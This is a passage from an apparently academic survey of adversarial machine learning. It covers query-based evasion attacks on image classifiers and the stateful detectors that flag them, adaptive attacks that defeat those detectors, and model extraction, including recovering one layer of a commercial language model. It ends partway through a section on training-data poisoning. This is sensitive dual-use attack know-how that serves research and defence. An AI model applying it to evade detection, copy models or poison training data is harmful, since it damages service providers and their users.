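Defenders countered transfer attacks fairly effectively by training the target on adversarial examples built against several other networks. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) reports that this worked against nearly all the attacks in a 2017 competition. Targeted attacks and attacks on large networks also transfer less reliably. These weaknesses led researchers to methods that search for adversarial examples on the target itself.

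### Estimating the gradient from scores

If the classifier returns its scores, the attacker can measure the slope for a pixel value by raising it slightly, lowering it by the same amount, and comparing the results:

∂f/∂xᵢ ≈ [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

Here f is the quantity the attacker wants to increase, such as the score of a wrong class minus the score of the right one, and eᵢ is a change to pixel value i alone. If f is −0.412 when the pixel value is 0.49 and −0.408 when it is 0.51, the slope is 0.004/0.02, or 0.2.

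This method, known as finite differences, takes two queries per pixel value. One complete gradient takes 6,144 queries for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, and an attack needs many gradients. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) describes how attackers reduced the number of queries. The earliest attack of this kind measured slopes pixel by pixel. Later ones grouped the pixels or changed all of them at once along random directions. The NES attack, named after a technique called natural evolution strategies, weights each random direction by how much the score changes along it. An attack called ECO searches over a discrete set of changes instead of using gradients.

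In Li and colleagues' targeted tests on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, NES needed a median of 1,961 queries and ECO needed 760. On ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 classes, the medians were 10,213 for NES and 3,066 for ECO.

A defender can train the network to withstand these attacks or alter the scores it returns. Adversarial training alternates between building adversarial examples against the current network and updating the weights so that it labels them correctly. In *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (2022), Sizhe Chen and colleagues compared defences against an attacker limited to 2,500 queries and to changes of at most 8 out of 255 brightness levels per pixel value. Adversarial training was the best of the earlier defences and kept an accuracy of 67.44% under a score-based attack on CIFAR-10. Their own defence, which alters the scores to mislead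 the attacker's search, kept 80.59%. Altering the scores does not hinder an attacker who uses only the labels, however.

### Following the boundary with labels alone

Labels give no information about slopes in most places, because a small change to a picture of a clearly recognisable cat leaves the label the same. They become informative at the boundary between labels, where a small change can switch one to another. Label-only attacks therefore start with a picture that already has the wrong label and work back towards the original.

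Brendel and colleagues introduced the Boundary Attack, which they describe as the first effective label-only attack on networks for natural photographs. An untargeted attack starts from random noise, and a targeted one starts from any picture of the target class. At each step, the attacker moves the current picture slightly in a random direction that keeps its distance to the original picture constant, then moves it slightly towards the original. If the label is still wrong, the attacker keeps the new picture. Otherwise, it discards the move and tries another.

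The attacker also uses the answers to help set the step size. If the boundary is nearly flat at the scale of the sideways moves, about half of those moves should leave the input misclassified. When far fewer do, the attacker takes smaller steps.

On ResNet-50, a network for ImageNet, the Boundary Attack's median squared change per pixel value was 1.0 × 10⁻⁷. Two well-known white-box attacks reached 0.75 × 10⁻⁷ and 2.2 × 10⁻⁷, so the Boundary Attack did about as well without any access to gradients. It needed an average of 1.2 million queries per picture before it stopped improving, but a usable result came much sooner. In one example, after about 10,000 queries, people could clearly recognise a tiger cat that the network still labelled a Dalmatian.

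When Brendel and colleagues attacked the same picture ten times, the runs ended at essentially two different solutions, at similar distances. This illustrates that on a curved boundary, an attacker can't tell from any one run whether a closer solution exists elsewhere.

The Boundary Attack learns little from the moves it discards. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, found a way to use every answer. From a point x on the boundary, the attacker tries B short steps of length δ in random directions u₁, …, u_B and calculates

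g = (1/B) Σ φ(x + δu_b) · u_b

where φ is +1 if the step gives the wrong label the attacker wants and −1 if it does not.

The average g points across the boundary into the region of wrong labels. Suppose the boundary is a vertical line and the network mislabels everything to its right. The steps (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) land on the right and stay as they are. The steps (−0.6, 0.8) and (−1, 0) land on the left, so the minus sign reverses them to (0.6, −0.8) and (1, 0). All four then point to the right, and their average is (0.75, −0.15). The vertical parts tend to cancel because they don't affect which side a step lands on, while the horizontal parts all point right and add up.

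With many features, the estimate is much rougher. In 3,072 dimensions, a random direction is almost parallel to any given boundary, and on average only about 1.4% of its length points across it. By a rough calculation for a flat boundary, an estimate from 100 queries is about 82 degrees off the true direction, and one from 1,000 queries is about 65 degrees off. Even the 100-query estimate points partly in the right direction, and the attacker can correct it in the next round.

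Curvature adds a separate error. Chen and colleagues prove that the cosine of the angle between the expected estimate and the true gradient is at least

1 − 9L²δ²d² / (8‖∇S‖²)

where d is the number of pixel values, S is the margin by which the wrong class wins, and L limits how quickly the gradient of S changes from place to place. A cosine of 1 means perfect agreement. The error vanishes as δ shrinks, and to keep it small the attacker should choose δ in proportion to 1/d. But tiny steps are useful only very close to the boundary. Further away, all of them return the same label and the average is just noise.

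Each round of the attack therefore includes a binary search for the boundary. For example, if the original picture is the point (0, 0) and the boundary is the vertical line x₁ = 3, an attacker that has reached (3, 4) is at a distance of 5 from the original. It estimates the direction and steps across the boundary to (5, 4). If the label there were still correct, it would halve the step until the label was wrong. It then searches along the line from (5, 4) back to the original and meets the boundary at (3, 2.4), which reduces the distance to 3.84. Another round with the same step size reduces it to 3.33. The nearest boundary point is (3, 0), where the line to the original is perpendicular to the boundary and further steps don't reduce the distance.

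Chen and colleagues compared their method with the Boundary Attack under equal query budgets. These are the median ℓ₂ distances for untargeted attacks on two ResNet networks:

| Queries | CIFAR-10, Boundary Attack | CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump | ImageNet, Boundary Attack | ImageNet, HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.78 | 0.56 | 36.86 | 9.75 |
| 5,000 | 2.34 | 0.21 | 31.95 | 2.30 |
| 20,000 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 2.71 | 0.84 |

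A distance of 0.56 on CIFAR-10 means that each pixel value changes by less than 3 out of 255 brightness levels on average. Targeted attacks are harder. On ImageNet, the median distance for a targeted HopSkipJump attack was still 10.95 after 20,000 queries, and Chen and colleagues suspect that an unlucky starting image can trap the search at a poor solution.

Later work reduced the number of queries needed to compare directions. In *ADBA* (2024), the attacker ranks two directions without finding exactly where either one meets the boundary. The attacker only needs to find a distance at which the label changes in one direction but not the other, and the direction in which it changes is better. This avoids most of the queries that a precise binary search would need. Tests on six image classifiers showed higher success rates with a limited number of queries.

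### Probing malware detectors

A malware author cannot alter a program as freely as a picture, because the program must still run and do its damage. Vorobeychik points out that most malware research measures changes with the same kinds of distance used for pictures, even though researchers widely recognise that these don't capture this constraint.

Sethi, Kantardzic and Ryu (2018), in *'Security Theater'*, studied an attacker who sees only whether a classifier accepts an input and does not care which malicious input gets through. One attack starts from a few inputs known to pass, tries random variations, and keeps those the classifier accepts. The attacker then mixes pairs of accepted inputs to produce new ones in bulk. Across ten data sets, three of them from cybersecurity, the attacks achieved an average evasion rate of over 95% against classifiers with accuracies above 90%.

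The attack succeeds partly because its goal is loose. A mixture of two accepted inputs is likely to be accepted too, and the procedure never checks whether the mixture corresponds to working malware. The attack still shows that accuracy on ordinary data is weak evidence of a classifier's security. Sethi and colleagues also note that probes arrive through the same channel as other users' inputs and can look just like them, but they expect that a blacklist that recognises approximate matches could stop an attack based on variations of known inputs.

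### Recognising a prober by similar queries

The simplest defence is to limit the number of queries, but the limit has to be strict to be effective. In 2019, Google's image recognition service allowed 1,800 requests per minute, according to Chen and colleagues. At that rate, the Boundary Attack's 1.2 million queries take about 11 hours, and the 1,000 queries in the first row of the table take about 33 seconds. A limit low enough to prevent such an attack would also block many paying customers, and an attacker can get around it by opening more accounts.

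Stateful defences instead store past queries and react when a new one is too similar to a stored one. The methods above all produce similar queries because they make small changes to one picture. Li and colleagues found that consecutive queries in three attacks on ImageNet were 20 to 380 times closer together than random pairs of ordinary pictures.

The original stateful defence, from 2019, compared each query with earlier ones from the same account and banned the account after a detection. But a false alarm locks out an innocent customer, and an attacker with many accounts can switch to another. The defence also cleared its memory after each detection to save computing time. In Li and colleagues' tests, it flagged fewer than 2% of attack queries, and between 78% and 100% of persistent attackers succeeded.

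Li and colleagues designed Blacklight to compare every query with those from all accounts. It rounds the pixel values coarsely to remove tiny changes, then writes them in one row and slides a window along it. A CIFAR-10 picture gives a row of 3,072 values, so a window of 20 values has 3,053 possible positions. Blacklight applies a one-way hash function to each window, which turns its contents into a number that reveals nothing about them. The hash also depends on a secret random value that the defender changes regularly. Blacklight sorts the 3,053 numbers numerically and keeps the first 50 as the picture's fingerprint.

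Blacklight rejects a query if its fingerprint shares more than 25 numbers with any stored fingerprint. Changing one pixel value affects at most 20 windows and, on average, only about a third of one number in the fingerprint. To get down to 25 matches, an attacker would have to alter roughly half of the windows, which takes at least 76 well-spaced changes that are large enough to survive the rounding. The attacker also can't predict which windows will end up in the fingerprint, because they don't know the secret value.

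The table gives the results for targeted attacks on ImageNet. The query counts in the second column are for attacks without a defence.

| Attack | Median queries to succeed | Average queries before detection | Share of attack queries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECO (scores) | 3,066 | 2 | 99.9% |
| NES (scores) | 10,213 | 3 | 97.6% |
| NES (labels) | over 100,000 | 6 | 95.2% |
| HopSkipJump (labels) | 12,625 | 7 | 98.3% |
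| Boundary Attack (labels) | 69,509 | 48 | 94.9% |

When Blacklight rejected the queries it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries on any of the study's four image datasets. The share of queries flagged matters more than how soon the first one is flagged, because an attacker who can switch accounts can continue after being detected until they have enough useful answers.

Fewer than 0.1% of ordinary test pictures caused a false alarm. At that rate, a service that receives a million pictures a day would wrongly reject up to 1,000 of them. This is tolerable if the service only rejects the picture, but much less so if it also closes the sender's account. Li and colleagues chose rejection partly for this reason. They also considered sending false answers to suspected attackers, but this requires more computation and careful record-keeping.

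A lower threshold catches more attacks and causes more false alarms. When Li and colleagues allowed the attacker three times the usual change to each picture, Blacklight detected only 75% of Boundary Attacks and 55% of HopSkipJump attacks on CIFAR-10. Lowering the threshold from 25 matches to 15 raised these figures to 100% and 70%, but also raised the false alarm rate to 0.74%. Real services might have a higher false alarm rate, because customers may send the same photograph twice or submit successive frames of a video, while the test collections consist of separate pictures. Malware scanners face a similar problem when software companies check successive versions of a program.

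Li and colleagues also tried to defeat Blacklight, their own system. Adding noise to the queries or rotating and shifting the pictures made many attacks fail, and Blacklight detected every attack that succeeded. An attacker can also stop after each rejection and wait for Blacklight to clear its store. If Blacklight clears it once a day, the fastest attack would take about three years.

### Attackers who learn from rejections

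Li and colleagues argued that evading this kind of detection is extremely difficult, because an attacker would have to make every query different from all the others and still end up with a picture close to the original. But only the final picture has to be close to the original, so the earlier queries can be further apart, as long as the answers to them still help locate the boundary.

Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, showed that attackers can exploit this gap. An attacker whose query is rejected learns that it was too similar to an earlier one. Their attacker uses these responses to learn how much its queries must differ and adapts later ones accordingly. It does not need to know in advance whether a defence is in place or which one it is.

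Feng and colleagues applied this idea to six existing attacks, including NES, HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack, and tested them against four stateful defences. One was Blacklight, and another protects a malware classifier for industrial devices by comparing each program with earlier submissions from the same account. They confirmed that Blacklight completely stopped the ordinary attacks, even when the attacker disguised its queries with random transformations. With the best adapted attack, success rates rose to almost 100% against each defence on multiple data sets, using numbers of queries that they considered practical.

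These results differ from Blacklight's original ones mainly because the attacker is different. Li and colleagues tested countermeasures, but these added a fixed kind of disguise or required complete knowledge of the system. None used the rejections to adjust the size of the changes during the attack.

Defenders can respond by changing what counts as similar or what happens after a match. Feng and colleagues tried several of these changes, and their attacks kept a high success rate. Defenders can also add random noise to every query before classifying it, which makes the answers less reliable whether or not the defence recognises an attack. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, found that the protection depends on how large this noise is compared with the attacker's own random steps.

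## When can an attacker copy the classifier itself?

Papernot and colleagues trained substitute networks that were poor classifiers but good enough for building adversarial examples. In model extraction, an attacker uses queries to build a copy of a classifier, and may want a copy good enough to replace the original. Whether that is possible depends mainly on the type of classifier and how much information it returns for each query.

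### Accuracy and fidelity

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two measures of an attacker's success. Accuracy is the share of inputs that the copy labels correctly. Fidelity is the share of inputs to which the copy gives the same label as the original, mistakes included. Suppose a spam filter labels 90 out of 100 messages correctly. A copy that labels all 100 correctly has an accuracy of 100% but a fidelity of 90%, because it disagrees with the filter on the ten messages the filter got wrong. If the copy instead gave every message the same label as the filter, its fidelity would be 100% and its accuracy 90%.

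Someone who wants to stop paying for a service needs an accurate copy, but an attacker who wants to evade the classifier needs a faithful one, because evasion exploits the classifier's mistakes. If a spam filter passes every message that contains "invoice", an accurate copy will not have this flaw, so a spammer who studies the copy will never find it. A faithful copy will have the flaw, and the spammer can search for it with white-box methods without sending the filter more queries. When Jagielski and colleagues built adversarial examples on almost perfectly faithful copies of networks, all of the examples transferred to the originals.

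The highest fidelity is functional equivalence, where the copy and the original give the same output for every input. No method can achieve this efficiently for all networks. Jagielski and colleagues construct networks that, like Lowd and Meek's filter with only two accepted inputs, force the attacker to search by trial and error. These networks output zero except in one tiny region. If that region depends on k features with p values each, finding it can take on the order of p^k queries. The efficient attacks all rely on the target having a structure that makes this search unnecessary.

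### Solving for the weights

Logistic regression is a linear classifier that returns a probability,

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β))

where the bias β plays the role of the threshold. Rearranging this formula gives

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = w·x + β

so every answer gives the attacker a linear equation in the d weights and the bias. With d + 1 unknowns, d + 1 queries are enough, provided that none of the equations follows from the others.

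With two features, the attacker needs three queries:

| Query | Probability returned | ln(p/(1 − p)) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.2689 | −1 | β = −1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.7311 | 1 | w₁ + β = 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.1192 | −2 | w₂ + β = −2 |

The solution is w₁ = 2, w₂ = −1 and β = −1. The attacker now has the whole classifier, including its decision boundary, 2x₁ − x₂ = 1. None of the queries depended on an earlier answer, so the attacker could have sent all three at once.

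Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) first demonstrated the attack on commercial services in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. They trained models in their own accounts at Amazon and BigML, then copied them through the services' public interfaces. Copying a classifier of handwritten digits from Amazon took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and cost 7 cents. Copying a model that predicted income took 1,485 queries, because Amazon had sorted the numerical features into ranges and the researchers first had to find the boundaries of those ranges. Both copies matched the originals on every input they tested.

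BigML sold access to decision trees, which classify an input through a series of simple tests on its features. A tree has no weights to solve for, so the researchers used the confidence value BigML returned with each classification. This value usually differed between end points of the tree, which let them tell which one an input had reached. They then changed one feature at a time to work out the tests along each path. Copying a tree for credit risk took 1,150 queries.

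In local tests, Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average to copy a two-class logistic regression model. Google charged at least $0.50 per 1,000 queries at the time, so a copy would have cost about 2 cents at that rate. The number of queries depends on the number of weights, not on how much data the owner paid to collect. Raising the price would not solve the problem. For a model with d input features, anyone who needed more than d + 1 predictions would still save money by copying it, and honest customers would pay more.

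A provider can also round the probabilities, which affects most users very little but doesn't protect the classifier much. With two decimal places, the answers in the table become 0.27, 0.73 and 0.12, and the attacker calculates weights of 1.99 and −1.00 and a bias of −0.99. In Tramèr and colleagues' tests on classifiers with several classes, rounding to four or five decimals had no effect. Rounding to two or three weakened the attack, but it still worked far better than attacks that used only labels.

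Keeping the training data private does not necessarily protect the model. Differential privacy limits how much any single training record can affect the result. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of a learner that ignores its data and sets every weight to zero. This learner is perfectly private, but an attacker can still recover its weights by solving equations.

### Copying from labels

If a provider returns only labels, the attacker has no equations to solve but can still copy the classifier with more queries. Tramèr and colleagues ran Lowd and Meek's line searches against two-class linear models and needed about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as with probabilities. Returning only labels also hurts honest users more than rounding does. For example, a bank whose staff review uncertain cases needs to know which cases are uncertain.

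The attack needed fewer queries with active learning, in which the learner chooses which examples to have labeled. At any point in the attack, many classifiers are consistent with the answers so far. A query is useful only if some of these classifiers would label it differently from others, since the answer then rules some of them out. The binary search for a threshold is the simplest case.

When a classifier has dozens of weights, an attacker cannot keep track of all the candidates. Tramèr and colleagues instead trained a copy on the answers they had. They then sent new queries close to the copy's decision boundary, where it was least certain, and retrained it with the new answers. After an average of 827 queries, the copies of linear models agreed with the originals on over 99% of inputs.

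Copying small neural networks with about the same agreement took an average of 108,200 queries, and choosing the queries adaptively hardly helped. That many queries would have cost $54 at Google's minimum price. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that larger attacks of this kind would be cheaper than paying for the service.

Later attacks needed fewer queries but more data. Jagielski and colleagues copied a classifier of photographed house numbers with only 250 queries. The copy was 95.8% accurate, compared with 97.4% for the original. However, the attacker already had the original's 73,257 training images and lacked only the labels. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) argues that the reported successes of model extraction are mostly due to this kind of access to data and drastically overstate the threat.

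Another experiment by Jagielski and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Their target was a network trained on a billion private Instagram images. They used it to label about 130,000 public photographs and trained a new network on the results. The correct class was among the new network's five best guesses for 84.8% of test pictures. The same network trained on the photographs' public labels instead reached 83.5%, so access to the private model added only 1.3 percentage points.

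A provider who can't prevent copying may still be able to prove it with a watermark, such as a set of unusual answers to secret inputs that the owner trains into the model. If a competitor's model gives the same answers, it is probably a copy. Watermarks barely affect honest users, who are unlikely to send the secret inputs. But they work only if the owner can query the suspected copy, so they don't help against a spammer who uses a copy privately to plan how to evade the original.

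Randomness in training also limits a copy's fidelity. Jagielski and colleagues trained copies of a classifier for pictures of clothing, and these agreed with the original on 93.4% of test pictures. When the copies started from the same random weights and saw the examples in the same order, agreement rose only to 93.7%. The remaining differences came from tiny variations in how graphics processors do the same calculation. On adversarial examples, which matter most for evasion, agreement was only 67.1% without the same starting weights and order, and 73.6% with them.

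### Reading a network's weights from its bends

An attacker can get closer to functional equivalence by calculating a network's weights instead of training a copy. The usual target is a network of ReLU units. Each unit returns max(0, z), where z is the weighted sum of its inputs plus a bias, so it is off when z is negative and on when z is positive. The network's output is a linear function of its input until a unit switches on or off. The slope then changes abruptly, and the attacker can calculate the unit's weights from that change.

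Take a network with two inputs and two hidden units:

f(x) = 3·max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ − 1) + 2·max(0, x₁ + x₂)

The attacker sees only the value of f. It holds x₂ at 1 and looks at both ends of a line. At x₁ = 0, the output is 2 and rises with slope 2. At x₁ = 3, it is 20 and rises with slope 8. If the output bends only once in between, the bend must be where the lines 2 + 2x₁ and 8x₁ − 4 cross, which is at x₁ = 1 with an output of 4. A query at (1, 1) returns 4, which confirms that there is one bend. A different value would have meant several bends, and the attacker would have divided the line into shorter pieces.

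The attacker then measures the slopes on both sides of (1, 1). As the unit switches on, the slope in x₁ rises from 2 to 8, a change of 6, and the slope in x₂ falls from 2 to −1, a change of −3. The other hidden unit is on throughout, so it doesn't affect these changes. Their ratio, 2 to −1, is therefore the ratio of the first unit's weights. If the weights are taken as 2 and −1, the bias must be −1 because the unit switches at (1, 1). The attacker now knows that the unit switches on the hyperplane 2x₁ − x₂ = 1.

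Queries cannot determine the scale of the weights, because doubling the unit's weights and bias and halving the factor 3 in front leaves every output unchanged. The attacker can therefore pick any scale, but must still find out on which side of the hyperplane the unit is active, because a unit with weights −2 and 1 and bias 1 would produce the same change in slope.

Jagielski and colleagues used this method on networks with one hidden layer. For a network with 100,000 parameters (weights and biases), they needed about 1.2 million queries, and the copy classified only 2 of 10,000 test images differently from the original. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) extended the method to deeper networks. An attacker who has recovered the first layer can calculate its outputs and treat them as the inputs to the next layer. The table below gives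 some of the paper's results.

| Hidden units per layer | Parameters | Approximate queries |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 100,480 | 3 million |
| 40, 20 | 4,020 | 370,000 |
| 20, 10, 10 | 1,110 | 230,000 |

For the largest network, the copy's output never differed from the original's by more than about 0.00000004. At Google's 2016 price, the three million queries would have cost about $1,500.

Weight recovery is much more fragile than the attack on logistic regression because the attacker must know how many layers and units the network has and must see raw outputs with 64-bit precision. If the attacker measures a slope from two inputs 0.0001 apart and the provider adds random noise of up to 0.001 to each output, the error in the slope can be as large as 20, while the change the attacker wants to measure is 6. Jagielski and colleagues acknowledge that adding noise, withholding some of the scores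 or returning only labels would each defeat their version of the attack. But noise also makes the scores less reliable for honest users, and if it is different each time, an attacker can reduce the error by a factor of ten by sending the same query 100 times and averaging the results.

For deep networks, the main obstacle was finding which side of its hyperplane each unit is active on. A layer of 256 units has 2^256 possible combinations of sides, far too many to try. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) replaced this search with a method that took 30 minutes on a 256-core computer for a network with eight hidden layers and 1.2 million parameters. But an attacker must also recover the hyperplanes themselves, and according to *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025), earlier researchers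 had managed this only in networks with at most three layers.

### Bends in the decision boundary

With label-only access, the attacker can't see the output bend, but the decision boundary also bends where it crosses a hidden unit's hyperplane. Suppose the network above flags an input when f(x) is greater than 10. The boundary is the line x₁ + x₂ = 5 when the first unit is off and 8x₁ − x₂ = 13 when it is on. The two lines meet at (2, 3), which lies on the unit's hyperplane, 2x₁ − x₂ = 1. So an attacker who follows the boundary until it changes direction has found a point where a hidden unit switches.

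One bend gives only part of the hyperplane, in this case a single point on a line. The attacker needs several bends from the same unit and has to work out which ones belong together. The first label-only attack, in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Yi Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024), worked on networks with up to about 100,000 parameters but no more than four hidden units. Nearly all the parameters were weights connecting these few units to many inputs. Extracting even a network with 1,029 parameters took about 670,000 queries.

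Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, moved to a much larger network, with 832 hidden units in four layers and 935,370 parameters. To find the side on which a unit is on, they walk along the decision boundary in both directions from a bend and measure how far it is to the next bend caused by a later layer. A unit influences later layers only while it is on, so the next bend tends to come sooner on that side. The difference is small and sometimes misleading, and the attacker takes a majority vote over many bends. To limit the chance of a wrong verdict to α, the number of walks should be at least

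N ≥ ln(1/α) / (2δ²)

where δ is how far the share of correct votes exceeds one half. If 55% of the votes are correct and α is 1%, this comes to 921 walks. Some units needed even more.

Carlini and colleagues recovered most weights to 18 bits of precision or better, but they tested the stages of the attack separately, assuming at each layer that the attacker already had perfect copies of the earlier ones. They calculated slopes from the network's formula instead of estimating them from labels. They also left out the time to sort about a million bends by unit, which would have taken weeks with a simple method. Counting gives a minimum number of queries, as it did for the threshold. About 935,000 parameters at 18 bits each make 17 million bits, and a label from one of ten classes conveys at most 3.3 bits, so any label-only attack needs at least five million queries for this precision.

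Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, found a more basic problem. Some units in trained networks are on for almost every input, so they cause no bends for an attacker to find. The attacker can't ignore these units, because they affect everything in later layers. Finding an input that turns one off can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with the network's depth. Ito and colleagues' solution uses the fact that a unit that is always on is a linear function, so the attacker can recover its combined effect with the next layer from the bends that the next layer's units cause. The copy is correct for inputs that leave the unit on.

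*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) presents a complete label-only attack, with an efficient way to find the side of its boundary on which each unit is active. *Normal Alignment* (2026) improves the majority vote, and its tests used images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels. According to *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), the efficient weight-recovery attacks rely on high precision and on small, simple networks, so they do not apply to larger image networks that calculate with 16-bit numbers.

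Defenders can also change the network instead of its answers, so honest users still get full scores. The TraintoDefend method alters how similar the units' weights are, which makes it harder to sort the measured points by unit. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) describes a sorting method that overcomes it.

### One layer of a language model

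No one has recovered all the weights of a large commercial model in this way, but researchers have recovered a single layer. A language model chooses the next word, or part of a word, by scoring every entry in its vocabulary. It calculates these scores by multiplying its final internal state, a list of h numbers, by a large matrix. If h were 2 and the vocabulary had 50,000 entries, every list of 50,000 scores would be a combination of the same two lists. An attacker who collects enough score lists can therefore find h by counting how many are independent, and can recover the matrix except for ambiguities like the unknown scale of a ReLU unit.

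In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered this matrix for OpenAI's models ada and babbage for less than $20 and found that h was 1,024 and 2,048, respectively. They also determined h for the more capable gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that recovering its matrix would cost less than $2,000 in queries. The matrix is used only in the last step of the calculation, so an attacker who has it cannot generate text without the rest of the model.

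Providers can prevent this calculation by withholding the scores, as with simpler classifiers. But this also takes the scores away from developers who use them to measure a model's confidence or compare possible answers. An attacker can still train its own model on the text the service returns.

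## What is the smallest change to a training set that yields the attacker's model?

A poisoning attacker changes a classifier through its training data, whereas an attacker who only probes or copies a classifier leaves it unchanged. Like the teacher in machine teaching, the poisoning attacker knows the target model θ* and the learning algorithm. The attacker looks for the smallest change to the training set that makes the learner arrive at or near θ*.

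The teaching dimension of a target model is the size of the smallest training set that makes a given learner produce exactly that model. It is two for the hyperplane taught to a hard-margin support vector machine (SVM) in the first section, and d + 1 for a bell-shaped distribution in d dimensions taught to a learner that calculates the mean and spread of its data.

A poisoning attacker usually starts from data that other people collected and wants to change it as little as possible. Zhu and colleagues describe three ways to state such a problem. The teacher, here the attacker, can minimise the cost of getting the learner within a set distance of the target, get the learner as close as possible on a fixed budget, or minimise a weighted sum of distance and cost.

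### Risk, effort and the learner's own problem

Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, chose the weighted sum. Their optimal training-set attack is the solution to

minimise R(θ_D) + E(D, D₀) over D, where θ_D minimises O(D, θ) over θ.

D₀ is the clean training set and D is the poisoned one. O is the learner's objective, for example its training loss plus a penalty on large weights, so θ_D is the model an unsuspecting operator gets by training on D.

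R is the attacker risk, which measures how far θ_D is from what the attacker wants. For an attacker with a target model, Mei and Zhu use half the squared distance, ½‖θ_D − θ*‖². If the attacker only wants the model to meet a condition, such as a slope of at least zero, R is zero when the model meets it and infinite otherwise. E is the attacker effort, which measures how much the attacker changes D₀ to get D. There can also be hard limits on D. For example, the attacker may be able to change features but not labels, or no more than a certain number of examples.

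The ridge regression learner from the first section shows how these parts interact. It fits y = θx by minimising (θx − y)² + θ², and it learns θ = 1/2 from the single example x = 1, y = 1. Suppose the attacker wants θ = 1, can change only y, and pays an effort of (c/2)(y − 1)². At x = 1 the learner always returns θ = y/2, so the attacker minimises

½(y/2 − 1)² + (c/2)(y − 1)².

With c = 0.1, the best choice is y ≈ 1.71, which gives θ ≈ 0.86. The attacker stops short of its target because getting closer would take more effort than the improvement justifies. With c = 0.01, it goes further, to y ≈ 1.96 and θ ≈ 0.98. It reaches θ = 1 only if effort is not penalized (c = 0).

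If the attacker can change x but not y, the learner returns θ = x/(x² + 1), which is at most 1/2. The clean example already gives θ = 1/2, so no change to x would bring θ closer to the attacker's target.

The effort term mostly stands for the risk of discovery. An attacker who knows how the operator inspects the data can build that inspection into the problem directly. Zhu (2018), in *Machine Teaching and its Applications*, calls this a camouflage attack. The attacker picks training examples from an innocent-looking collection. These examples pass a statistical comparison with the rest of the collection but train a classifier for a different, secret task. In one case, the training set consists of newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey, and the secret task is to tell Christian posts from atheist ones.

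### Replacing the training run with an equation

Mei and Zhu's attack is a bilevel optimisation problem, because the learner's minimisation is nested inside the attacker's. In the ridge example, a short formula gives the learned model for any y. Most learners have no such formula, and the direct way to find the effect of a poisoned training set is to train on it. A set of 4,601 emails with 57 features each contains 262,257 numbers, so an attacker who nudged each number in turn would have to train the model more than 262,000 times to find the direction of a single step.

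Bilevel problems are NP-hard in general. Zhu and colleagues note that even simple teaching problems include subset sum, which was also an obstacle for Lowd and Meek's attacker. Moving the data further in one direction can also reverse its effect on the model. In the ridge example with y fixed, θ rises with x until x = 1 and then falls, so an attacker who moves in small steps can end up at a local optimum that is not the best overall.

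Mei and Zhu's method avoids most of the retraining. It requires that the attacker can change the data continuously and that the learner's objective is convex. A convex objective is shaped like a bowl and has no false bottoms. If it is also smooth, its gradient is zero at the bottom and nowhere else, so "θ minimises O" means the same as

f(D, θ) = ∇θ O(D, θ) = 0.

This equation replaces the inner optimisation problem. If the learner's parameters are constrained, the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions replace the problem instead. These conditions add a multiplier for each constraint, and the multiplier of an inequality constraint must be zero unless the constraint holds with equality.

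The attacker now needs to know how θ moves when the data move. After a small change to D, θ has to shift by just enough to keep f at zero. The implicit function theorem turns this into a formula,

dθ/dD = −(∂f/∂θ)⁻¹ (∂f/∂D).

The second factor measures how much a change in the data shifts the gradient of the learner's objective. The first measures how far the model moves in response, which depends on how sharply the objective curves around its minimum. In the ridge example, f is x(θx − y) + θ, apart from a factor of 2. At x = 1, ∂f/∂θ is 2 and ∂f/∂y is −1, so dθ/dy is 1/2. Differentiating θ = y/2 gives the same answer, but the attacker didn't need that formula. The theorem requires ∂f/∂θ to be invertible. If the objective were flat in some direction, many models would fit equally well and the data would not determine which one the learner chose.

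With this derivative, the attacker can take projected gradient steps,

D ← Proj[ D − α( ∇θR · dθ/dD + ∇_D E ) ],

where α is the step size and Proj moves the result to the nearest data set the attacker may use, for example by resetting a negative word frequency to zero. After each step the attacker trains the model once on the new data and recalculates the derivative. In the ridge example with c = 0.1 and α = 1, the first step raises y from 1 to 1.25 and θ from 0.5 to 0.625. The second raises y to about 1.41 and θ to 0.71, and further steps approach the optimum at 1.71 and 0.86.

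The KKT conditions also show which examples are worth changing. An SVM's weights are a weighted sum of its training examples. An example that lies safely on the correct side of the boundary has a coefficient of zero in that sum, so a small change to it has no effect on the model. The attacker has to change the support vectors, which are the examples that lie close to the boundary or on the wrong side of it.

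### Flattening a regression line

For ordinary least squares, the attacker can solve the problem by hand. Take five points with x = −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and y = 4, 3, 3, 1, 1. The fitted slope is a weighted sum of the y values,

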